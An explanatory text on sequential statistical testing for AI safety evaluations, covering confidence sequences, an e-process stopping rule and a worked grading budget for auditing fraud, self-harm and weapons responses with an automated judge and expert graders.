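Evaluators often check the results as grades come in and stop once the answer looks clear. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because each look is another chance to be misled by luck. In a simulation in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), six models were equally good, and an evaluator checked their ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% gave a wrong ranking at some point in 30% to 51% of runs. A method designed for repeated looks gave one in 1.6% of runs.

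Such methods often use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. The evaluator can then stop at any time, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A natural rule, used in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), is to stop when the whole interval is on one side of the limit.

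The simplest confidence sequences are too wide for rare failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives one that divides the allowed error probability among all possible sample sizes. At 95% confidence, its interval after 10,000 grades extends 3.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to establish that a failure rate is below 1%.

A better way to rule out a failure rate of p₀ or higher is to keep a running product that starts at 1. The evaluator grades randomly chosen responses and multiplies the product by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) after each pass and by p₁/p₀ after each failure, where p₁ is one-fifth of p₀. If the true rate is p₀ or higher, the product doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check it after every grade and stop when it reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a more general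 version, called an e-process, for evaluations that grade only a selected part of the pool.

For a limit of 1%, the product reaches 20 after 373 passes without a failure, and each failure adds 200 to the number of passes required. A single test planned in advance would need 299 passes without a failure, so being able to check the results at any time takes about 25% more grades in the best case. For any other small limit p₀, the rule requires about 3.7/p₀ passes, plus 2/p₀ for each failure.

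### A plan for three harm categories

Suppose a developer wants to test a system on fraud, self-harm and weapons, with 10,000 responses in each category. A judge's grade costs one cent and an expert's costs $5, and the evaluator can afford 6,000 expert grades. The developer has set maximum failure rates of 1% for fraud, 2% for self-harm and 0.5% for weapons. The evaluator needs to determine whether these 30,000 responses meet the limits, not whether the system's future responses would.

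Before grading starts, the evaluator writes down the limits, the impact scores, the stopping rule and the judge's version. A response counts as a failure if at least two of three experts would fail it. Two experts grade it first, and a third grades it only if the first two disagree. No response gets more than three grades, because further grades of a disputed response would add little information about the category's failure rate.

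In the pilot, the judge grades every item, at a total cost of 300 dollars. In each category, two experts then grade 50 random items that the judge flagged and 50 random items that it passed, which takes 600 grades in total. Nearly all of these grades count towards the later steps.

The pilot can show that a limit is untestable. If each expert mistakenly failed 10% of harmless responses at random, a majority of a three-expert panel would still fail 2.8% of them, which is above the self-harm limit. The evaluator would then have to rewrite the rubric before buying more grades. If experts instead almost always agree on fraud and weapons but disagree on 30% of the self-harm flags, one expert is enough for a first reading of the fraud and weapons passes, and two more read any response that the first expert fails.

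**Flags.** Experts check every flag. The confirmed failures determine how many more failures the judge's passes could contain before the category reaches its limit:

| | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1% (100 responses) | 2% (200) | 0.5% (50) |
| Judge's flags | 244 | 476 | 109 |
| Failures confirmed by experts | 45 | 80 | 9 |
| Further failures that would reach the limit | 55 | 120 | 41 |
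| As a share of the judge's passes (p₀) | 0.56% | 1.26% | 0.41% |
| Audited passes needed if none fails | 662 | 295 | 902 |
| Extra passes for each failure found | 356 | 158 | 484 |

For the **random audit**, experts read passes drawn at random from each category, including those the judge is most confident about. The evaluator draws with replacement and counts a response again if it comes up twice, so that the product rule holds exactly. The second-to-last row gives the minimum number of grades for each category, and no other category may use those grades.

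Weapons gets 49% of the audited passes and self-harm 16%. If the true failure rates were 0.5% for fraud, 1% for self-harm and 0.1% for weapons, Neyman allocation without a judge, used to estimate the average failure rate of the whole suite, would give self-harm 49% and weapons 16%. That split would measure the average well but leave too few grades to test the strictest limit.

**Search.** The evaluator sets aside 300 grades to look for severe failures. The system reruns prompts in order of impact times estimated failure rate, highest first, with a cap of 20 runs per prompt, and experts check what the judge flags. These results go to the people who fix the system and don't count towards the failure rates.

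The expert grades are divided as follows:

| Use | Expert grades |
|---|---|
| Flags, with a third expert where two disagree | 1,840 |
| Random audit, with two experts per self-harm response | 2,150 |
| Pilot grades that the later steps don't need | 100 |
| Search for severe failures | 300 |
| Reserve | 1,610 |

Grading of a category stops once the category meets its limit or fails. It meets the limit when its product reaches 20, and it fails if the confirmed failures alone reach the limit, for example 100 for fraud. When experts find failures among the passes, the reserve pays for longer audits, and it is large enough to do so for at least three such failures. If the reserve runs out before the category meets its limit or fails, the result for that category is "undecided".

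The 5% error probability applies to each category separately. To keep the probability of wrongly clearing any of the three categories below 5%, each product would have to reach 60 instead of 20. That would take 37% more audited passes and use about half the reserve.

For each category, the evaluator reports the limit, the decision, the number of flags and confirmed failures, and the number of passes audited and failures found among them. The report should also give the share of verdicts on which experts disagreed. A separate table should list the failures from the search, with their impact scores and the number of runs for each prompt. If the judge's version changes, the old flags and audit no longer show what the judge misses, so the evaluator has to repeat both before using the new version to clear another system.
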